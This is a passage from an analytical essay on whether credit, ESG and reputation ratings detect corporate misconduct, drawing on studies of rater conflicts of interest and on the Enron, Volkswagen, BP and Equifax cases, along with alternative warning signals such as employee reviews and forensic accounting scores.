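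The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Two findings suggest which changes mattered, though neither comes from random assignment. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Audit firms whose client had just been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Checking auditors' work may therefore help even if the conflict of interest remains. Higher pay alone probably would not, because an unchecked auditor could take the money without reporting more accurately.

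Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They measured its effects over only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors too.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share reports without paying. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but charged different customers.

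In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the period when Moody's charged issuers but S&P did not as a natural experiment, in which circumstances separate two groups almost as an experimenter would. During that period, which ended in July 1974, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the change, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

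Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the agency was responding to its new customers.

However, a company that pays a rating agency may also tell it more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. On this view, S&P's ratings rose because issuers gave it good news that was not in public documents.

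The selective rise in ratings doesn't show whether S&P was favoring its customers or using better information, because private information may be most useful for weak borrowers, whose public accounts leave the most doubt. A better test would be whether the bonds that S&P rated more generously after 1974 later defaulted more often than other bonds with the same grade. If so, S&P was too generous, and if not, the bonds deserved their grades. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can favor its customers a little and still get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones.

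Whichever explanation is right, a small rise in bond ratings is much less serious than the invented readings in Gujarat. Bond issuers publish accounts that investors can compare with the rating, and a default eventually exposes a bad rating. The auditors in Gujarat had little reason to expect that anyone would measure the plants' pollution again.

### A third credit rating agency

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the work of the two dominant agencies, S&P and Moody's, got worse as competition from Fitch increased. Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers and new management. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely between industries, so they could check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more where Fitch had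 gained more ground.

As Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to bond yields, which reflect investors' view of the risk. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Agencies class bonds rated BBB or better as "investment grade" and the rest as "speculative". In one version of the analysis, using S&P's ratings, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

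Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch didn't grow faster in more profitable industries or in those with more borrowing. Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so it hadn't grown mainly where default was hard to predict. The results also held when the researchers replaced Fitch's actual market share with one projected from its 1995 share. These checks make a causal explanation fairly convincing, though less so than random assignment would.

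Companies shopping around for the best rating are an unlikely cause, since S&P and Moody's rate almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn instead suggest that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect theirs. This applies Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation to the raters.

More competition doesn't always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which a second agency's arrival improved the quality of insurance company ratings, and another in which competition made share analysts more accurate. Investors indirectly pay analysts, who soon find out whether their short-term forecasts were right. Like bond raters, who may wait years for a default, ESG raters rarely get such quick feedback, so having more ESG raters would not necessarily improve ratings.

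### Why some factory auditors find more

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified it under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

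Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so differences between good and bad factories can't explain the results. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested it did not base that decision on the factory's record.

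The choice of auditors also mattered. Teams reported fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before, perhaps because returning auditors look for the same problems again or become friendly with the managers. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer. So did all-male teams, probably in part because most of the workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, according to the researchers' interviews.

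Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this study had no back-checks, so it can't show how many violations the auditors missed. Some teams might have listed more violations because they were fussier. But the number of violations on a factory's record clearly depends partly on who did the audit and who paid for it. An ESG rater who treats audit results as facts about the factory will include those differences in the score.

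### Companies that seek out a certificate

In the cases so far, raters did not choose companies based on their conduct, and most companies had little choice about being rated. But companies decide for themselves whether to apply for voluntary certificates, and those with something to hide may be the most eager to apply. Economists call this **adverse selection**.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices for a fee, with websites that didn't. He used data from a separate service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites, which have more reason to want a seal and more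 opportunities to misbehave.

A well-known retailer gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains more, since the seal may keep visitors who would otherwise leave. A strict certifier would turn such sites away, but Edelman found that the certifiers did little to verify applicants' conduct. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised.

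A certifier can reject only bad applicants and still produce a misleading seal. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 websites are untrustworthy. Half of those apply for the seal, compared with a fifth of the 970 sound ones. The certifier rejects a third of the untrustworthy applicants and none of the others. As a result, about 5% of the sites with the seal are untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

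| | Untrustworthy | Sound | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With seal | 10 | 194 | 4.9% |
| Without seal | 20 | 776 | 2.5% |

The certifier has not rejected any applicant unfairly, yet a site with the seal is about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The seal would be a good sign only if the certifier rejected more than 60% of untrustworthy applicants. A stricter test might also discourage some of them from applying.

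Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, which doesn't show that getting one makes a site behave worse. The comparison also applies less to certificates that nearly every company in an industry needs to do business. But when an award or badge is optional, a company's decision to apply may itself be evidence against it.

### Lighter penalties for a good name

Prosecutors may trust a well-rated company more than they should, just as customers do. Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich looked for this halo effect in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2015) by studying companies that US authorities penalised for bribing foreign officials. Companies with better social responsibility scores tended to receive smaller fines for comparable offences. Customers might favour a responsible company because they expect better products or support its charitable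 donations. Those reasons shouldn't matter to a prosecutor, so Hong and Liskovich attribute the smaller fines to a halo effect.

The scores were not randomly assigned, and responsible companies may have cooperated more or had better compliance programmes, either of which US prosecutors can properly reward. However, Tran and O'Sullivan found a similar pattern in SEC enforcement.

A discount on fines for well-rated companies would distort later tests of ratings. Suppose a researcher counts a bribery case as serious if the fine is over $10 million. Two companies pay the same bribe. The one with a poor rating is fined $12 million, and the one with a good rating gets a third off and pays $8 million. Only the first case counts as serious, so the ratings appear to predict serious bribery, although the two companies behaved identically.

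Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the size of the bribe, the tonnes of pollution or the number of injuries instead of the penalty. In Chatterji and colleagues' study, for example, KLD's concerns predicted emissions as well as fines, and a halo can't easily explain the link with emissions. Lighter fines would also weaken the argument that a good reputation deters misconduct, because a company that expects leniency has less to lose.

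### Raters that companies do not pay

The evidence on who pays raters applies only partly to *Fortune* and ESG raters. *Fortune* doesn't charge companies for a place on its list, and investors pay for most ESG ratings. These raters have no direct reason to please the companies they judge, unless they also sell those companies advice or the right to use a logo.

Investors can also want a particular rating, and a fund that already owns a company's bonds would usually like them to be rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters favour the positions of the investors who pay them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a distorted rating more easily. Charging investors changes the direction of the pressure on raters and may reduce it, but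 doesn't remove it.

The results on checking apply more widely. The Gujarat reform made auditors independent of the plants and sent someone to repeat their measurements. A magazine that takes no money from companies provides only the independence, and the experiment can't show how much that would achieve alone. Better incentives helped in Gujarat because the auditors could go inside the plants and measure the pollution, which most rankers can't do.

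A rater's independence can conflict with its access to information, because a company is more likely to open its records to a rater it has hired. This could be why issuer-paid credit ratings became more accurate. Auditors in Gujarat had both independence and access because the regulator could require plants to admit auditors they had not chosen. A private rater lacks this power and usually has to rely on public documents or whatever the company agrees to show.

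### The European Union's rules for ESG raters

The European Union has tried to limit some of these conflicts with a regulation on ESG ratings, adopted in 2024 and applying from 2 July 2026. Raters operating in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator, which can inspect and fine them. They must also publish information about their methods, including whether a rating covers only financial risks to the company or also the company's effects on people and the environment.

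The main conflict-of-interest rule bars a legal entity that issues ESG ratings from also selling consulting, credit ratings or audits. This goes further than requiring disclosure, and it would have affected ISS's advice business in the 2000s. But a sister company in the same group can still sell consulting, so some of the financial interest may remain.

The regulation still allows companies to choose and pay their own raters. It also lets raters keep their own methods; Berg, Jay and colleagues opposed imposing a single one. Investors will be able to see more clearly how a rater reached its grade, but the grade can still rest on information that the company supplied and nobody checked. Existing raters had a few months after July 2026 to apply for authorisation, so it is too early to measure whether the rules have made ratings more accurate.

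## Companies rated highly before exposure, and one flagged in advance

Large studies can estimate how often ratings miss misconduct. A single case with clear dates can show what the raters were looking at when they missed it, which large studies rarely do. Enron, Volkswagen and BP were all rated well in some way shortly before a scandal or disaster. By contrast, MSCI reportedly gave Equifax its lowest possible grade a year before hackers stole the company's data.

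### Enron

Enron started as a gas pipeline company and became the largest trader of gas and electricity in the United States. Baird and Picker (2002), in *Enron*, reprinted what *Fortune* had published about the company before its collapse. Enron ranked first among pipeline companies in the magazine's 1996 survey, with a score of 7.78. It ranked first again in February 2001, ten months before it went bankrupt, with a score of 8.29, compared with 6.86 for the runner-up.

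Enron is better known for its title as America's "most innovative" company, which it held for either five or six years running, depending on the source. Six is almost certainly right. *Fortune*'s articles show that Enron won in 1996 and 1997. Enron (2000) claimed five years in a press release that December, before the 2001 survey came out, and Clikeman, in *Enron*, writing after the collapse, counts six. Some who give five, such as Buildings' *Bottom Line Energy Issues* (2001), seem to have relied on the press release, since they list the same honours in nearly the same words. (Even the magazine lost count. Fortune (2000) wrote "four years in a row" when it should have been five.)

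Enron may have deserved its title for innovation, since it did create new markets in gas and power. The executives who voted for it could have been right about that and still known nothing about its accounts. But they also ranked Enron first for quality of management in 2000, and the same excuse doesn't cover that ranking.

After Enron's bankruptcy, Boyle (2002) pointed out in *The Shiniest Reputations In Tarnished Times*, a *Fortune* article, that the company had never made the overall top ten. This is true but a weak defence, since the magazine had ranked Enron 25th on its world list in October 2000. Boyle also noted that reputation closely follows the share price. Cisco, for example, dropped from second to 11th after its shares lost 53% in a year. Enron's shares had returned 89% in 2000, which probably explains some of its high score in early 2001.

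*Fortune*'s reporters were less impressed with Enron than its survey respondents were. An August 1996 article reported critics' complaints about aggressive accounting and noted that a $367 million gain from selling shares in a subsidiary had helped Enron reach its 1995 profit of about $520 million. On 5 March 2001, two weeks after Enron topped its industry again, Bethany McLean wrote in the magazine that the company's accounts were nearly impenetrable. She reported that its operations had brought in only $100 million of cash in the first nine months of 2000. When she asked credit analysts how Enron made its money, S&P's analyst said, "If you figure it out, let me know", and Fitch's asked, "Do you have a year?"

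Both agencies then rated Enron BBB+, which is investment grade. Neither had discovered that Enron was keeping debt off its balance sheet through partnerships, some run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The table covers the last seven weeks, using testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* (2002), the record of a hearing that March.

| Date in 2001 | What happened | Share price | Credit ratings |
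|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Enron reports a $618 million quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity | | Moody's begins a review |
| 22–25 October | News breaks of an SEC inquiry, and Fastow leaves | $20.65, then $16.41 | S&P and Fitch warn of possible downgrades |
| 29 October–5 November | | | All three agencies downgrade Enron but keep it at investment grade |
| 8 November | Enron admits overstating its profits by over $500 million since 1997 | $8.41 | Still investment grade |
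| 28 November | A rescue merger with a competitor, Dynegy, falls through | Just over $1 | All three cut Enron to junk |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | | |

During these weeks S&P was still reassuring investors. On 29 October one of its analysts said on CNN that Enron's chances of keeping roughly the same rating were "excellent in the long term". On 2 November Ronald Barone, who managed S&P's work on Enron, told investors he was confident there were "no more surprises to come". He later explained to the senators that Enron's new managers had told him so.

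The agencies' main defence was that Enron had deceived them. Barone testified that S&P had asked about off-balance-sheet partnerships in October 1999. Enron responded with presentations it called a "kitchen sink analysis", but these left out the partnerships that mattered. It also disguised almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. John Diaz of Moody's said his agency had no power to investigate. Senator Fred Thompson summarised part of the agencies' position, which was that they "are not auditors" and had to rely on the accounts Arthur Andersen had approved.

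This has some merit, because no analyst can add up loans that a company has hidden from both the agency and the public. The agencies had also rated Enron less favorably than *Fortune*'s respondents had. More than 60% of the companies that Fitch rated in the same sector had a higher rating than Enron's BBB+. Enron paid for its ratings, as issuers do, and campaigned for years for better ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them*, its chairman, Kenneth Lay, phoned the agencies himself, but Diaz said that nothing came of the calls.

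But Enron's 1999 annual report did mention, in very opaque terms, deals with entities run by its finance chief. In October 2002, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs wrote that the rating agencies had asked too few probing questions and had generally accepted what Enron's officials told them. Its companion statement, *Financial Oversight of Enron*, adds that S&P's analysts had not read Enron's proxy statement and didn't know what information it might contain. A US company sends this document to shareholders before a vote, and an analyst would look there for deals between the company and its executives.

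The deception also can't explain why the agencies waited until 28 November, since Enron had admitted the false profits three weeks earlier. They were waiting for the Dynegy merger, which might have saved the company. They may also have worried that a downgrade would set off "rating triggers", clauses in some of Enron's contracts that made debts due at once if its rating fell too far. Both reasons are understandable, but investors can't expect an early warning from an agency that has to worry the warning will bankrupt the company.

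A Wall Street analyst told the committee that he had recommended Enron's shares partly because the credit agencies, which could see confidential information, seemed comfortable with the company. An investor who heard from both would have counted two favourable opinions that rested partly on the same evidence, which Enron had supplied.

Howard Schilit, a financial analyst, told senators in February 2002 that he had found several problems in Enron's public filings by reading them the night before. By then he knew that Enron had collapsed, and roughly why. His testimony shows that the filings contained warning signs, but not that he would have picked out Enron in 2000 from all the other companies with strange footnotes.

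### Volkswagen

Unlike *Fortune*'s survey, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which honoured Volkswagen, were supposed to take account of whether companies obeyed the law. They list the companies with the best sustainability scores in each industry. RobecoSAM, an investment firm, produced the scores and ran the indices with S&P Dow Jones Indices.

On 11 September 2015, Volkswagen (2015) announced that it had come first among 33 car companies, with 91 points out of 100. It scored 89 for its environmental record and received full marks for climate strategy and for "codes of conduct, compliance and anti-corruption".

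At the time, millions of Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned on the full emission controls only when it detected one, according to The CSR Journal's *Volkswagen to be removed from the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices*. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency made this public on 18 September, a week after Volkswagen's announcement.

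The new edition of the indices took effect on Monday 21 September, and Volkswagen's shares fell by almost 18% that day. Autoblog's *VW stock delisted from Dow Jones Sustainability Index* (2015) reprints the index owners' 29 September statement that they would remove the company on 6 October, less than four weeks after it received its new title.

According to the statement, any potential problem at a member company automatically triggers a review, and a committee then decides whether the company can stay. RobecoSAM and its partner followed this procedure promptly. But the review starts only after somebody else has found the problem, so investors learned nothing from the removal that newspapers hadn't already reported.

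RobecoSAM assessed companies on more than 100 criteria that it considered financially material. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Results Announced for 2015 Dow Jones Sustainability Indices Review* (2015) reports that companies scored highest on codes of conduct, compliance and bribery, and lowest on operational eco-efficiency, or how cleanly they run their operations. Scores for social and environmental reporting had improved most since the year before. These results aren't surprising, because writing a code of conduct is much easier than cleaning up a factory. Volkswagen's full marks for compliance therefore came in an area where large companies generally did well, and probably did little to set it apart.

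RobecoSAM can't fairly be blamed for not finding the software. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University had published road tests in which two diesel cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Both were Volkswagens, but the published report didn't name the makes. US regulators, who could refuse to approve new models, still needed more than a year to get an admission. RobecoSAM can be criticised, however, for giving Volkswagen full marks for compliance. It could confirm that the company had rules and a department to enforce them, but full marks suggest that people were following the rules.

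In its 2017 annual report, Volkswagen says it had also held top positions with Sustainalytics, FTSE4Good and another research firm, oekom, before the scandal, and that raters later downgraded or removed it. An investor who checked several raters in early September 2015 would have found a fair amount of agreement. But none of these raters tested exhaust fumes on the road, so their agreement was not evidence about the cars' emissions.

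### BP

Volkswagen had falsified the test results, but BP's injury figures were misleading even without being falsified, because they measured a different danger from the one that killed people.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Faulty instruments had shown the level falling while it was rising. The liquid gushed from a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

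An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reviewed BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge its *process safety*, meaning its control of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable, and said other companies had done the same.

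The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the same vent stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. A vapour release that hurts nobody doesn't raise the injury rate, but it is one of the best warnings of an explosion that a refinery can get. Managers who watched only the injury rate were therefore ignoring their most useful evidence.

Shortly before the explosion, consultants surveyed the refinery's workers for its manager and found an exceptional fear of a catastrophe. In December 2000, by contrast, Enron's employees helped their company reach 22nd place in *Fortune*'s list of the best employers, which relied mainly on a survey of randomly chosen staff. The difference makes sense, because refinery workers can see corroded pipes and broken gauges, but few people at Enron could see how the partnerships worked. A staff survey reveals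 more about hidden misconduct when more of the staff are in a position to notice it.

On 20 April 2010, five years after Texas City, gas and oil burst out of a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people and sank the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was hiring from the drilling company Transocean. The US offshore regulator had honoured the rig's safety record the year before. Managers from BP and Transocean were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

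That record was apparently genuine, but a crew can avoid falls and crushed fingers for seven years without learning to tell whether a well is sealed. A few hours before the explosion, the team on the rig misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well wasn't sealed. In January 2011, the national commission on the disaster blamed a series of mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had cemented the well. The commission considered the mistakes so systematic that they cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. BP companies pleaded guilty to crimes over both disasters.

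A company's injury rate can fall even in a year when it has a fatal disaster. In 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, as measured by the rate and potential severity of its incidents. Nine of the 11 people killed on the Deepwater Horizon in 2010 were its employees. The statement caused outrage, but the arithmetic behind it was probably correct. In a company with 18,000 full-time workers, about Transocean's size, nine deaths raise the injury rate by only 0.05 per 200,000 hours worked, which a slight fall in minor injuries elsewhere would offset.

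BP had been in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices too. Their owners removed it about six weeks after the explosion.

### Equifax

Equifax, which keeps credit records on hundreds of millions of people, announced on 7 September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The thefts affected about 147 million people. MSCI says it had cut Equifax to CCC, its lowest grade, in August 2016 because of weak data security.

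The hackers got in through a flaw in a common piece of web software. The software's developers had released a fix in March 2017, but Equifax did not install it on the system the hackers attacked, and the hackers took data from May until late July. MSCI could not have foreseen that flaw in 2016. It also could not see a 2015 internal audit that, according to a later US Senate investigation, had found thousands of known weaknesses Equifax had left unfixed. But some of Equifax's security problems were already public. In May 2016, news broke that thieves had taken tax forms belonging to employees of the supermarket chain Kroger from an Equifax website.

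MSCI's downgrade looks like a good warning from public information, because MSCI noticed a small failure, connected it to poor precautions and lowered the grade before the large failure happened. However, judging whether the grade was informative or lucky requires knowing how many other companies were rated CCC and suffered no breach, and people who tell the story usually leave that number out.

In a hypothetical example, a rater covers 2,000 companies and gives 100 of them its lowest grade. Over the next year, 20 of the 2,000 suffer a serious data breach. The table compares a lowest grade assigned at random with one given to breached companies about three times as often as to others.

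| | Worthless grade | Useful grade |
|---|---|---|
| Breached companies with the lowest grade (expected) | 1 | 3 |
| Companies with the lowest grade and no breach (expected) | 99 | 97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | About 3 |
| Chance of at least one correct warning | 64% | 96% |

Even the worthless rater has a 64% chance of having at least one correct warning to advertise. The useful rater's chance is 96%, only 1.5 times as high, so hearing about one correct warning should barely change anyone's mind about a rater.

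MSCI's warning about Equifax was better than this because it got the reason right as well as the company. If one low grade in five is for data security, a rater grading at random has only about an 18% chance of giving such a grade to at least one of the 20 breached companies, so luck is a less convincing explanation. But MSCI grades companies on many kinds of risk, from pollution to corruption, and each gives it another chance of a match to publicise afterwards. MSCI could largely settle the question by listing every company it marked down for data security in 2016 and showing how many had a serious breach.

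### Choosing cases by their outcome

People remember Enron, Volkswagen and BP because they failed badly. Anyone who chooses cases by how badly the company failed will find some that were highly rated, however good the ratings are. In the invented example of 1,000 companies at the start, the rating was informative, but 24 of the 60 fraudulent companies still had a good grade. Looking only at those 24 would leave out the 36 that the rater caught.

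Even a complete collection of famous scandals would be misleading, because a good rating helps to make a scandal famous. "Most sustainable carmaker cheated on emissions" is a much better headline than the same news about a company with a poor grade. Suppose 60% of frauds occur at companies the rater had graded poorly, and journalists write about a fraud five times as often when the company had a good grade. The well-rated companies would then account for 77% of the coverage, although they committed only 40% of the frauds. Readers would conclude from the coverage that the rater catches 23% of frauds instead of 60%.

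Still, a single case can show that a high rating does not rule out fraud. Volkswagen had full marks for compliance from RobecoSAM during one of the largest frauds in the history of the car industry. Cases can also show how a rating went wrong, which statistics often do not. A regression would not have shown that S&P's analysts had skipped the proxy statement, or that BP's managers were using an injury rate when they needed a count of leaks. These details help in designing a rating, because a rater can fix the first problem by reading more, but the second needs a different measure.

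To find out how often highly rated companies turn out badly, researchers have to start with lists made before the outcomes were known. Enron was one of 61 industry leaders in *Fortune*'s survey of February 2001, and Volkswagen was one of 24 in the sustainability indices of September 2015. Researchers could follow every company on such a list for five years, along with similar companies that were not leaders, and count the serious scandals in both groups. They would need to combine many years of lists to tell whether the leaders did better, because a single year's list is too short. If Volkswagen had been the only one of the 24 leaders to have a serious scandal, the rate would be about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 21%.

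## Whether other sources warn earlier

RobecoSAM removed Volkswagen from its indices after a regulator exposed the cheating, and the credit agencies began to downgrade Enron only after its troubles were in the news. If other people regularly find misconduct before raters do, their methods may show what ratings lack.

### Who brings fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and excluded those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the exposure. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* in the Enron case, although the press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower.

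In 64 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share | Median length of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 1.4 years |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 1.2 years |
| Share analysts | 21 | 14% | 0.8 years |
| Industry regulators and other public bodies | 20 | 13% | 1.2 years |
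| News media | 20 | 13% | 1.3 years |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 1.7 years |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 1.9 years |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% | 1.1 years |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 1.2 years |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2.4 years |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to police company accounts, together exposed the same number of frauds as employees did. The study's table does not list raters. A poor rating might still have prompted an analyst or a journalist to look more closely, but the study would not show this because it credits only whoever started the exposure.

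The last column suggests that analysts catch frauds sooner than the SEC does, but the groups are small, and analysts and the SEC find different kinds of fraud. The shares also depend on difficult judgements about who detected each fraud first. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with 19% of cases and auditors with 14%.

The study counts successes but not how often employees or journalists accused an honest company, so it can't show whether their warnings are more reliable than a low rating. Testing that requires a prediction study, and researchers have run several on what employees write about their employers.

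### What employees write

On the website Glassdoor, employees anonymously give their employers star ratings, describe the pros and cons of the job, and offer advice to management. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) looked for words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that didn't. They combined the counts of these words into indices of misconduct risk and tested whether the indices predicted later violations.

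Some of the words, such as "unethical" and "harass", point fairly directly to misconduct. Others, such as "Saturday", seem harmless but may be more common where staff work long hours under pressure. Reviews can give a warning even if the people writing them don't know that anyone is breaking the law.

The study's main example is Wells Fargo, where staff opened about two million fake accounts to meet aggressive sales targets. In 2012, a year before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practice, an employee wrote on Glassdoor that "everyone lies about their numbers". According to the study's online supplement, the employee still gave the bank four or five stars out of five. The bank's risk index rose by more than two standard deviations between 2008 and 2013, but an investor who looked only at star ratings would have missed the warning.

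A test across many companies is stronger evidence than one well-chosen example. Campbell and Shang tried to predict which companies would have violations in at least two years between 2012 and 2017. They fitted a model to four-fifths of the companies, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 25 times, splitting the companies differently each time. The table shows the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen violator as riskier than a randomly chosen non-violator. Random guessing would score 50%.

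| What the model predicts | Without review text | With review text |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in two or more years | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| The same, for violations highly visible to staff | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Criminal violations | 78.7% | 80.7%* |

\* Improvement not statistically significant.

Nearly all the model's accuracy comes from facts an outsider can look up, such as the company's size, industry and past violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are repeat violators, and the model is allowed to wrongly flag 90 of the other 900. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, it catches about 46 violators without the text and 50 with it, a small gain with no additional false alarms.

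A past fine is a strong signal, but most companies have none in a given year, so review text should be more useful where there is no public record of violations. Campbell and Shang found it most useful for predicting over longer periods, particularly at companies with little history of violations. The indices also rose before employees filed whistleblower complaints, which suggests that reviews sometimes reflect trouble before anyone reports it officially.

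However, the study still predicts penalties, which are biased by where inspectors look. Good Jobs First, which runs the Violation Tracker database, says the study used its records. Words about pay and shifts may predict wage cases well but accounting fraud poorly.

Makridis and Zhou found in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct* that employees' overall ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the years when misconduct was happening but not yet public. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those more likely to be managers. Other staff seem to have learned of the misconduct only when the public did. Most of Enron's staff likewise could not see the partnerships, whereas BP's refinery workers could see the danger around them. Giving more weight to reviewers in a position to know about misconduct might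 therefore make ratings a better warning.

A company can weaken this source by encouraging loyal staff to post praise, or by making departing employees promise not to criticise it. The word index is harder to fake than star ratings, because few people would think to avoid the word "Saturday". But if investors began to act on the index, companies would have a reason to study it. Small companies may have too few reviews for word counts to be informative.

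### What the accounts give away

Forensic accounting scores use only a company's published accounts to detect signs that its profits are not real. The M-Score, which the accounting professor Messod Daniel Beneish devised in the 1990s, compares this year's accounts with last year's. One of its measures is the ratio of unpaid customer bills to sales. Invented sales never bring in cash, so they tend to pile up as unpaid bills.

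For example, if a company's sales rise from $100 million to $110 million while its customers' unpaid bills rise from $10 million to $22 million, those bills go from 10% of sales to 20%. This part of the score is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. An honest company with steady customers would score close to 1. Beneish also found that shrinking profit margins, rapid sales growth, a greater share of hard-to-value assets and a large gap between profits and cash helped identify manipulators.

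Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, developed a similar measure, the F-Score, from 676 companies that the SEC accused of misstating their accounts. Its simplest version uses items from the main financial statements:

- *Accruals* are the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, including changes in unpaid bills and unsold stock.
- *Soft assets* are everything except cash, property and equipment. Managers have more freedom to choose a value for these.
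- Performance measures include the change in cash sales and in the return on assets.

Fuller versions of the model add information such as leases, cuts in staff relative to assets, and the share price. The model turns its inputs into an estimated probability of misstatement, scaled so that a score of 1 means average risk.

Only 20% of public companies have an F-Score above 1.4, but over half of misstating companies do. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, better than the 1.7 for the model that included the GovernanceMetrics rating, although the two studies used different outcomes and samples. Average scores also start to rise up to three years before the misstatement. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers stretch the rules legally before they break them, or that they expand too fast and resort to manipulation when the growth doesn't come. In either case, scores will also rise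 at many companies whose managers are optimistic but never cheat.

False alarms are the main weakness. If one company-year in 250 contains a serious misstatement, 10,000 company-years contain 40. A score above 1.4 flags about 20 of these, along with about 1,980 sound company-years, or 99 false alarms for each correct warning. Beneish and Vorst compared seven fraud models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found that even the best had more than 100 false alarms per hit. They judged all seven too expensive for auditors to use. For investors, only the M-Score, and the F-Score at stricter cut-offs, brought a net benefit. The Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, reports that newer models nearly doubled the M-Score's success rate, but with far more false positives. Beneish invented the M-Score, which did best, so an independent check would be welcome.

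Investors can tolerate more false alarms than auditors because selling a share is cheaper than extending an audit, but they still gain little. In the whistleblower study, share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure. An investor who sells 101 equal holdings to avoid one such fall saves about 0.2% of their combined value. Trading costs, or a difference in returns between the shares sold and those bought instead, could easily cancel that saving.

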